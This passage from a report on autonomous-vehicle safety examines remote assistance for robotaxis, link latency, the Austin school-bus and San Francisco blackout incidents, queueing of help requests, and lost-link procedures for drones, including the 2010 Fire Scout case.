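**The backup can fail or do harm.** The guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. It proposes restarting the whole computer from a small core of verified software, which works only if the machine stays recoverable during the restart. Running the monitor on a separate computer avoids that delay but brings back the problems of shared power and wiring.

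A backup can run perfectly and still take the wrong action. The parcel van's only automatic response to a critical failure is an emergency stop. That suits a slow van on a quiet street, but on a freeway it would stop the vehicle in moving traffic because of leaves on a camera.

F3269 permits engineers to supply several backups and verify each for particular conditions. A car might brake in its lane on a city street, steer to the shoulder on a freeway, and stay still after any collision with a person. Several backups help only if the car can tell which condition applies. If the software misreads an impact, as Cruise's software did, the monitor can still select a manoeuvre that drags the victim, even though all three manoeuvres were verified.

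## Remote help: advice, remote driving and their limits

When a driverless car's software can't determine which manoeuvre fits the situation, it can request help from the operating company's staff, who may be thousands of kilometres away. How much protection they add depends on what the company lets them do and on what the car does when they are slow, absent or wrong.

### Who decides and who controls

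J3016 defines two kinds of remote work. In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives information or advice to a car that keeps driving itself, but only when the car meets something it can't manage. In *remote driving*, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and the car may have no automated driving system (ADS). Some companies also use *continuous supervision*, in which someone watches the car drive and steps in if it makes a mistake. Uber's operator in Tempe had this job, but from inside the car.

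| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | Continuous supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices a problem | The car, which then asks | The person | The person |
| Who steers and brakes | The car | The person | The car, until the person steps in |
| If the person does nothing | The car waits or carries out its own fallback | The car has no driver and must stop itself | The car carries on, mistake included |
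| If the person is wrong | The car does harm unless it rejects the advice | The car does harm unless a separate safeguard works | The person may cause a crash the car would have avoided |

Remote assistance is the form of remote help that copes best when no reply comes, but it can't help a car that fails to detect that it needs help. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car sent a crash alert to its operations centre, then began to pull over without waiting for a reply.

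Much of what the public knows about these jobs comes from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the company's remote staff to dispatchers, who give a truck driver information but never drive the truck. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

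Waymo's letter says that after a crash, an alert should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, but the car pulls over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. This is a good rule if the link is down, but a car that failed to detect a person underneath would repeat Cruise's mistake by pulling over.

Some companies also let staff move the car remotely. According to Tesla's letter, operators may take direct control as a last resort, when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this can move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.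 It is hard to distinguish from very slow remote driving, since a person decides that the car should move.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter gives an example of a request. A robotaxi arrives at a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls.

1. The car recognises that it is unsure and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan to Motional's centre in Las Vegas.
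3. An agent looks through the car's exterior cameras, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked area.
4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. If something is in the way, it stays where it is.
5. If the path is clear, the car drives on. If the agent can't solve the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

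Waymo's cars also ask for help when they could confidently proceed but might benefit from more context, and they keep driving while they wait. Waymo says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the great majority of its questions itself before an agent replies.

The check in step 4 matters because advice goes out of date. A path that was clear when the agent looked at it may have a cyclist in it by the time the car is ready to move. In one case Waymo describes, the car delayed taking a suggested path for this reason. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also blocks commands that have expired.

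### What the companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on 31 March 2026, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little because the cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility argued that the numbers would not be comparable because companies count differently.

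Waymo's staffing figures give a loose upper limit on how often its cars get remote help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars that drive more than 4 million miles a week. That is one hour of staff time for every 340 miles or so. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents did nothing else, they could answer about one request every 3 miles. The true rate must be lower, but we can't tell from these figures whether it is one request every 5 miles or every 500.

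Motional disclosed a trend instead of a rate. Help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now makes up about 6 per cent. This suggests that the software has improved at passing such obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew.

Publishing intervention rates would help the public judge how independent the cars are, but it could also do harm. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that pressure to reduce requests works against safety, because a company can improve its figure by making its cars request help less often in uncertain situations. It would be more useful to know how often remote staff give a wrong answer and how often the car acts on it. Asked whether remote help had ever contributed to a crash or near miss, Motional wrote that it had not, while Waymo and May Mobility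 treated their answers as confidential.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driving licence. Waymo trains them on the local road rules where its cars drive, and a team based in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Markey argues in his report that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one, since road rules differ. The concern is reasonable, but only error rates for each site could show whether overseas staff make more mistakes.

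### What delay means on the road

The report also collected one-way figures for *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
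| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

A remote driver sees the road as it was when the picture left the car, and the car receives each command a little after the driver gives it. If the delay is 150 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) covers 9 metres during the 0.3-second round trip. A one-second reaction time adds another 30 metres. If the delay rose to 500 milliseconds each way, the car would cover 30 metres during the round trip alone.

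At 10 mph, a car covers only 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, so Tesla's speed cap makes sense. Tesla also checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands. But it published no delay figures, and its figures matter most because Tesla is the company whose staff may drive its cars remotely.

Link delay matters much less for advice. If an agent takes five seconds to look at the scene and answer, a link with a 0.3-second round trip brings the total to 5.3 seconds. A car at 30 m/s travels 159 metres in that time, and only 9 of those metres are due to the link. Koopman thinks people often need far longer. He writes that ten seconds may be enough to take over on an empty highway, but someone who joins in the middle of a dangerous situation may need 45 seconds or a minute. People respond too slowly for remote advice to prevent a crash that is seconds away, however fast the link.

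Markey's report puts too much weight on short delays when it discusses remote advice. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. If a car needs an answer within half a second to avoid harm, it should be redesigned to avoid that harm without the answer.

Markey's staff and Waymo also disagree about whether distance matters. Waymo says the route through the network matters more, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's staff reply that the overseas delay is two-thirds higher. Light in an optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and the western United States, so distance probably explains more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

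### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, so state law required drivers on both sides to stop. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

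The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how an empty Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed in the eastbound lane next to it, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

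All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The Austin case is a clear counterexample. The claim is plausible when an agent suggests a path, because the car can use its own sensors to check whether anything is in the way. But a car asks what something means because its own evidence is inconclusive, so it has little to check the answer against. In Austin, the space beside the bus may have been clear, but the danger was that a child might step into it.

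Markey asks in his report whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw outdated images. Neither explanation fits well. The agent was in Michigan, and because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, a picture a quarter of a second old would have shown much the same scene. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or hurried. Waymo measures its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests.

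**How much should one answer count?** Suppose the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that it has stopped for an active school bus, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is active is still

0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99)

or about 2.3 per cent. A car that drove on after every "No" would pass an active bus about once in 43 times. If the car needed the same answer from two agents, the figure would fall to about one in 4,200, provided that their errors were independent. They might not be if both agents looked at the same dim picture.

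The car could also treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" would only make the car wait a minute. It should accept a "Yes" at once, but require more evidence before acting on a "No", or wait until the bus moves.

### A recall that did not end the problem

The January incident was one of a series. NHTSA (2025) had opened an investigation the previous October, after a Waymo car in Georgia drove round a stopped school bus while pupils were getting off. Given how many miles the fleet drove, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

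Waymo identified a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on, and updated the software on 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made changes. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

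The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils travel to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites the district's count of 19 incidents and asks whether the company had agreed. A car can easily check whether such a limit applies. It would probably have covered the car on East Oltorf Street, which was driving at 7:55 on a Monday morning.

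NHTSA began to examine the recall itself in November 2026. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but citations depend on a witness or a camera, and schools close for the summer.

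The January incident also shows why better driving software might not be enough. The car stopped, but a person's answer set it moving again. To prevent a repeat, Waymo would have to change the questions its cars send, how its staff answer them, or what the cars do with the answers.

### Is an assistant a driver?

According to Koopman, the industry holds that someone without a steering wheel isn't driving, so the computer is responsible for safety. He proposes asking instead whether the remote person's decision can harm anyone on the road. He argues that assistants are making driving decisions, whatever the company calls them, when they have to judge whether a light is red, whether a shape is a pedestrian, or whether a car can safely move after a crash.

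His main example comes from January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco entered a junction on a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

The companies are right that an assistant doesn't do what a driver does, because someone who sees a scene through cameras for a few seconds can't avoid collisions and shouldn't have to. But an assistant can still affect safety. In San Francisco and Austin, the ADS controlled the steering and brakes throughout, yet an assistant's mistake led it to break a basic traffic law.

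Koopman suggests that all remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. This would be hard to apply because the agent in Austin only answered a question about a bus, yet the answer made the car move. It seems more useful to base the standard for training, images and checking on how much harm each wrong answer could do. For example, a second person would not need to check an answer about whether a back seat is clean.

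Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible when its computer accepts bad advice, so that companies cannot shift the blame to their remote workers. He would still require licences, training records, regular skills tests, and logs showing who gave each answer. He also wants remote staff to work where local courts have jurisdiction over them.

### When the connection fails

A stopped car that loses its connection can usually stay where it is, though it may block the road. Losing the connection is harder to handle when the car is already moving under a remote operator's guidance. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was built to handle. A remote operator guides it in, and the connection drops halfway through. The automated driving system (ADS) would normally carry out the fallback, but nobody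 has shown that it can stop the car safely outside its ODD.

A car shouldn't need a remote operator to get through roadworks inside its ODD. If remote help is used to extend its range to roadworks outside the ODD, the car may have no dependable fallback when it loses contact with the operator. J3016 doesn't resolve this, because it requires a fallback when a car leaves its ODD, and this car had already left before it lost contact. A second radio network would make lost connections rarer, but the manufacturer still wouldn't control the phone masts or how many people use them.

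Brettin and colleagues propose a separate operational design domain for remote operation. An operator may guide the car only where it could still reach an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection. In their example, an automated driving system can drive on a highway in dry weather but not in rain. A remote operator may take over in rain if the car has a system that can bring it to a low-risk stop in that weather. If neither system can handle snow, the car may not drive in snow, even with an operator and a perfect signal.

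With this approach, the safety argument no longer depends on proving that a mobile network will never fail. But somebody has to build the fallback system, and it must work in conditions that the ADS couldn't handle. Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a Level 4 system, which remote operation is often supposed to make unnecessary. The fallback system's task is narrower, though. To stop safely among traffic cones, a car must find a clear space and avoid the workers, but it needn't work out where the diverted lane leads.

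In their letters, the companies describe a version of this protection. Waymo says that a car without a connection can drive on to a suitable place and pull over, and Motional and Nuro also describe automatic stops. These claims are convincing when the ADS can handle the situation and requested help only to confirm its decision, but less so when it requested help because it could not interpret the road.

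**Simply braking is a poor fallback.** *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a remotely driven car that brakes in a straight line when its signal drops. The simulation started from about 186,000 scenes of one vehicle following another, with positions and speeds taken from drone recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road. The driver behind could brake at up to 3.4 m/s². The ranges in the table come from two models of how that driver brakes.

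| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 to 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27 to 47% | 6 to 7% |
| 2 seconds | 49 to 73% | 19 to 35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65 to 86% | 37 to 83% |

These figures apply only when another vehicle is following. If that were so a fifth of the time, a 49 per cent collision rate would mean that about 10 per cent of lost connections ended in a collision. The scenes also come from one road, many are successive moments of the same pair of cars, and the simulated drivers neither swerve nor brake as hard as a frightened person might. Still, the simulation shows that a design that looks cautious can be dangerous if signals drop often, because the driver behind sees no reason for the car ahead to stop.

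Gentler braking makes the car less likely to be hit from behind but more likely to hit something ahead. From 50 km/h, a car stops in about 28 metres at 3.4 m/s² and 57 metres at 1.7 m/s², and in this design nobody steers while it brakes. Under one proposal, the remote driver would keep a corridor ahead free of obstacles so that the car always has room to stop. A long corridor would force the driver to go very slowly in busy streets, while a short one would require the hard braking that causes rear-end collisions.

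### Rules for remote staff

German law puts the main duty on the car. Brettin and colleagues explain that the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to recognise its limits and put itself into a state of minimal risk when it reaches them. On a strict reading, the car must stop before getting help. A separate ordinance requires a remote operator to assess the situation after such a manoeuvre.

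Since July 2025, Germany has also had an ordinance for cars that people drive remotely. It limits these cars to approved areas, with conditions on network coverage, weather, time and traffic. The car must be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ordinance does not specify in detail how, so it may allow the straight-line braking that did badly in the simulation.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government license companies that operate cars with no user in charge, but leaves most of the detail to later regulations. BSI Flex 1886, guidance from the British Standards Institution, is more specific but is not law. It says a remotely operated vehicle should be able to drive itself well enough to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails, and warns that stopping in a straight line will often not be low-risk. A companion guide covers the human side of remote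 operation.

California regulates remote staff as well as the cars. Zoox cites a state regulation that sets requirements for training and monitoring these staff, and Nuro says in its letter that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the company's California-based assistants and adds them to its permits.

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. He asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill on where remote staff may work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications they need and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Limits on location and delay would probably not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where the agent was in the United States and the bus was standing still. Reporting rules could do more good if they made companies count how often their cars followed wrong answers from remote staff.

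## When many machines need help together

A driverless car that stops at a junction to ask for advice does little harm if someone answers within ten seconds. If several hundred cars stop in the same hour, answers take longer, and the waiting cars begin to block ambulances, buses and each other.

*Correlated demand* occurs when one event makes many machines need the same limited resource at once, such as a remote agent, a phone line, a tow truck or a stretch of kerb. Every car may be working as its makers intended. In a *common fault*, a single defect or breakdown, such as a bad software update or a failed server, disables many machines together. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether one car, alone in the same place, would have coped. Extra staff can relieve correlated demand but can't repair a faulty update. A common fault also tends to cause correlated demand, because all the disabled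 cars need help.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could go and waited at the junction until someone replied.

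The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals, which the cars cross without notable trouble |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reaching the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
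| 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one unit |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

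Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is about two stops per car, not 1,500 stalled cars as some news reports said, and the count includes some cars that were only stuck in traffic. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks collected 62 cars. Waymo knows of two that police or firefighters moved, while SFMTA counts at least four such incidents and thinks its staff were too busy to record them all.

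Emergency services also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor called Waymo's chief executive. The city had the same problem in June 2025, when it got a response only after the mayor sent a text message.

Axios reported that mobile networks had also failed, and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote staff (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Waymo later blamed a backlog of requests, which better explains why so many cars eventually drove on, though some may have lost their signal too. The backlog doesn't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets, because passengers finished their trips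 and each empty car still had to cross dark junctions on its way back to a depot.

Managers could have recalled the fleet sooner, but the software also kept a car waiting in a junction for as long as nobody answered. Koopman was therefore only partly right when he told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system which pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, because it depends on a person for its fallback.

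### A queue of stopped cars

This calculation uses Waymo's figures of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote staff on duty. The other figures are assumptions, since Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help. The calculation also assumes that each answer takes 20 seconds, any agent can answer any question, and a car stands still until it gets a reply.

Seventy people giving three answers a minute can handle 210 requests a minute. If each car asks once in 30 minutes of driving, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute and keeps about 33 staff busy. If a blackout makes each car ask once every 10 minutes, requests start at 300 a minute, 90 more than the staff can answer. The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a stopped car sends no new requests. It settles when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer. If *w* is the number standing still, then

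(3,000 − *w*)/10 = 210

so *w* is 900. Each of these cars waits about 900/210, or 4.3 minutes. Almost 600 cars would be standing within ten minutes of the surge.

Tripling the requests therefore raises the number of stopped cars from 33 to 900. The tipping point is about one request every 14 minutes. At one every 12 minutes, 480 cars are stopped, so a company whose staff cope comfortably on a normal day may be closer to gridlock than it thinks.

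The table applies three remedies to this surge and to one twice as large.

| Remedy | Cars waiting in the road, one request every 10 minutes | The same, one every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,950 |
| Cars send half as many requests | 50 | 900 |
| 110 staff instead of 70 | 100 | 1,350 |
| Cars wait at most 30 seconds, then use their own fallback | Under 150 | Under 275 |

Cutting requests or adding staff works very well if someone has guessed the size of the surge correctly. A time limit works less well in the smaller surge but far better in the larger one, because it caps each car's wait however long the queue is. When the limit expires, the car must be able to do something sensible without help, such as crossing in turn or stopping at a kerb, but several hundred cars may not all find space at a kerb. Faster answers would also help, but hurried staff make mistakes, and in Austin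 one wrong answer sent a car past a school bus.

Aurora already requires its trucks to have a fallback for unanswered requests. In December, Waymo's cars apparently were connected but got no answer, so a fallback triggered only by a lost signal would not have started.

The example is more extreme than what happened in San Francisco, where 829 cars logged 1,593 long stops over eleven hours. But a local event can overload a shared pool of staff. If the other 2,171 cars in the imaginary fleet kept requesting help at the normal rate, the 829 in the blackout would exceed the remaining capacity by each asking more than once every six minutes. That could easily happen on a route with a dark traffic signal every few blocks. Cars in Phoenix would then wait longer for answers too. The real limit may be even lower, because Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that kind of question.

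Smith notes that photographs of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so answering requests in order of arrival can waste effort. The car at the back of a line can't move even if it gets its answer first. He suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests in a surge, which would make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

### What Waymo changed

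Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. Its director of product management told a city hearing that the company can now mark a region as blacked out, and that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic signals (Wang, 2026, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert warns managers when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo has trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by priority, but it wouldn't say when it would have more capacity.

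Removing the request is the right first step because it shortens the queue, but it also removes a human check. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that no longer requests help must detect an officer on its own. Waymo's November 2026 recall, over a car that stopped following an officer's directions after losing sight of them, suggests that this is still difficult.

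After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in traffic ran out of charge and blocked streets, Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. Waymo blamed heavy congestion and unplanned road closures, according to 箫雨 (2026) in *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应*. Changes to dark-signal requests would not have helped, because the cars were short of battery charge and tow trucks.

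Waymo prepared better for a storm on 18 November. It reduced its Bay Area fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled. Putting fewer cars on the road limits how many can need help, but this works only when somebody can forecast the trouble. Zoox told Markey that it also reduces the number of available robotaxis when its remote staff are stretched.

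### When one fault stops the fleet

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more (The Express Tribune, 2026). Police began receiving reports at 8.57 pm and suspected a system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stood in the main lanes of an expressway for over half an hour with passengers inside, and other vehicles hit some of them from behind. Customers couldn't get through to the help line (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Police reported no injuries.

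Apollo Go's customer service blamed network trouble, but EVMagz notes that Baidu had not officially given a cause. The failure stopped many cars at once, and the jammed help line shows how quickly a common fault creates many requests for help at the same time. The cars' fallback was to stop in the traffic lanes, which made the problem worse.

In August 2023, about ten driverless Cruise cars halted in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed poor mobile connections, which it attributed to crowds at a music festival elsewhere in the city. If so, the stoppage is hard to classify, because neither the cars nor the network had broken down. The cars would have been competing for bandwidth with thousands of festivalgoers, so Cruise could not have predicted the shortage from its own fleet's demand.

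Companies can limit how many cars a software fault affects by releasing each update to a few cars first. Suppose an update makes a car stop wrongly once in 100 hours. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, it would cause about 400 false stops on the first day. If only 40 cars had the update, there would be about four, enough for engineers to notice the fault and withdraw the update. A staged release does not protect against the failure of a server that every car depends on. It can also miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, since 40 cars could drive for months without encountering a blackout.

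### Thirty seconds, two minutes and an earthquake

California gave companies until 1 July 2026 to meet new duties towards emergency officials. California Insider reports that companies must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote person. The two-minute requests to leave or avoid an area, known as *geofencing* requests, come from the same rules. The state may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate one of these requests.

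The 30-second rule would have saved the city's dispatchers hours on hold, but answering a call quickly doesn't get a stopped car off the road. City staff first called at 5.28 pm about the car blocking the ambulance, and at 5.55 they called again to ask when Waymo's crew would arrive. Regulators would learn more from the time between the first call and a clear road than from the time taken to answer.

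Two minutes may be too short for cars already inside the area. In that time, a car covers a kilometre at 30 km/h but only about 170 metres in a jam moving at 5 km/h. In the incident near Grant Avenue, the city sent companies "avoid the area" messages at 5.32 and 5.37 pm, but at 5.53 a dispatcher was still on hold about the car in the way.

An earthquake that took down the phone network would make both duties impossible to fulfill, because officials could not reach the company or the cars. Remote advice would also stop, and Waymo could not alert its cars to a blackout. San Francisco's planners expect a major earthquake to cause gas leaks and fires and to damage evacuation routes.

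The cars would then have only their own fallback and whatever help people could give on the spot. Engineers could store the locations of evacuation routes and fire station entrances on board and program the car never to stop there. They could also program it to treat a lost connection and several dark traffic signals in a row as evidence of a disaster. Firefighters would also need a way to move a car without phoning anyone. At present they try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and then may get permission to drive it. If the company has to send the car a message to allow this, that step would fail too. Axios puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. If a tenth of them stopped in traffic lanes, and two firefighters needed five minutes to move each one, clearing them would take nearly 17 hours of firefighters' time.

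Human drivers also block roads in disasters, and SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the harm done by stalled robotaxis from the harm done by the blackout. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address, but the delayed ambulance is a good reason to disagree. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, exercises to test them, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want extra permits for large fleets (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). Koopman also proposes mock disasters with city officials at the companies' test sites. The most useful drill would begin by switching off the cars' phone connection.

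## Losing the link: aircraft that cannot stop

A driverless car that loses its phone connection can pull over and wait, but an aeroplane that loses its radio link has to keep flying until it can land, because its wings hold it up only while it moves. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low. An aircraft's fallback plan therefore has to include a route, enough energy and a landing, and it may have to work with nobody in control. Engineers call the loss of the control connection *lost link*.

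### From lost signal to landing

A typical lost-link procedure has five stages, though details vary between aircraft. The example here is a winged delivery drone flying at 30 m/s (67 mph), 12 kilometres from its base. The times are assumed.

1. **Detection.** The drone and its ground station exchange short messages several times a second. When the messages stop, the drone starts a timer. Brief gaps are common, for instance when a turn points the aerial away from the mast, so the procedure begins only after 10 seconds. The drone has flown 300 metres by then.
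2. **Reconnection.** The drone keeps to its planned route for another 30 seconds while it tries a second radio or another ground station. Some aircraft also climb, in case a hill is blocking the signal.
3. **Pre-planned route.** The drone flies a route that its operator loaded before take-off, either home or to another landing site. Flying 12 kilometres takes 400 seconds in still air but 600 against a headwind of 10 m/s. The software has to keep checking that the battery can cover the trip, and choose a nearer site when it can't.
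4. **Landing.** No remote pilot can check the site, so either the operator keeps people off it or the drone must be able to detect them.
5. **Flight termination.** If the drone can't follow the route or is about to leave its permitted area, a separate system ends the flight on purpose, by cutting the motors or opening a parachute.

Flight termination is the last resort because it turns a possible crash into a certain one. Losing the link does not justify it while the drone is still flying its planned route correctly.

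In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes such requirements into individual permissions. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) let Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, fly many drones at once on closed ground in summer 2025. Each drone needed a termination system independent of its main controls, and Wing had to check it before every flight. The automatic return had to keep each drone inside the permitted area, even if a straight line home crossed the boundary.

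### Why air traffic controllers need to know the route

Controllers can't give orders to an aircraft that has lost its link, but they can move other aircraft out of its way if they know where it will go. If they know only that it flies at 30 m/s, then after ten minutes it could be anywhere within 18 kilometres of where it lost the link, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. If they also know its route, they need to clear only a corridor perhaps 18 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide, or 36 square kilometres.

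Controllers also need to know when the aircraft will turn. If it continues on its cleared route for a fixed time before heading home, its pilot has a chance to phone them. In the United States, a larger unmanned aircraft can also switch its transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, to code 7400, which means lost link. An aircraft that worked out a better route in mid-flight might be harder to protect than one that followed a mediocre route the controllers already had.

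### The Fire Scout in 2010

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg), at Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, according to the Navy account in FlightGlobal. The helicopter should then have returned to the airfield, but "that did not happen as planned," a Navy commander told The New York Times, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

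The aircraft flew 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. The automatic return, meant to protect against a lost link, had a fault that was discovered only when the link was lost. The second ground station, a backup for stage 2, recovered the aircraft after stage 3 had sent it the wrong way. Controllers who had cleared the airspace along the planned return route would have cleared the wrong area.

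Testers can look for such faults by cutting the link over an empty range. One successful return is weak evidence, though, because the software may behave differently after a long flight, during a turn, or just after the operator changes a setting. The tests need to cover link loss in each of these conditions.

### Garmin Autoland in 2025

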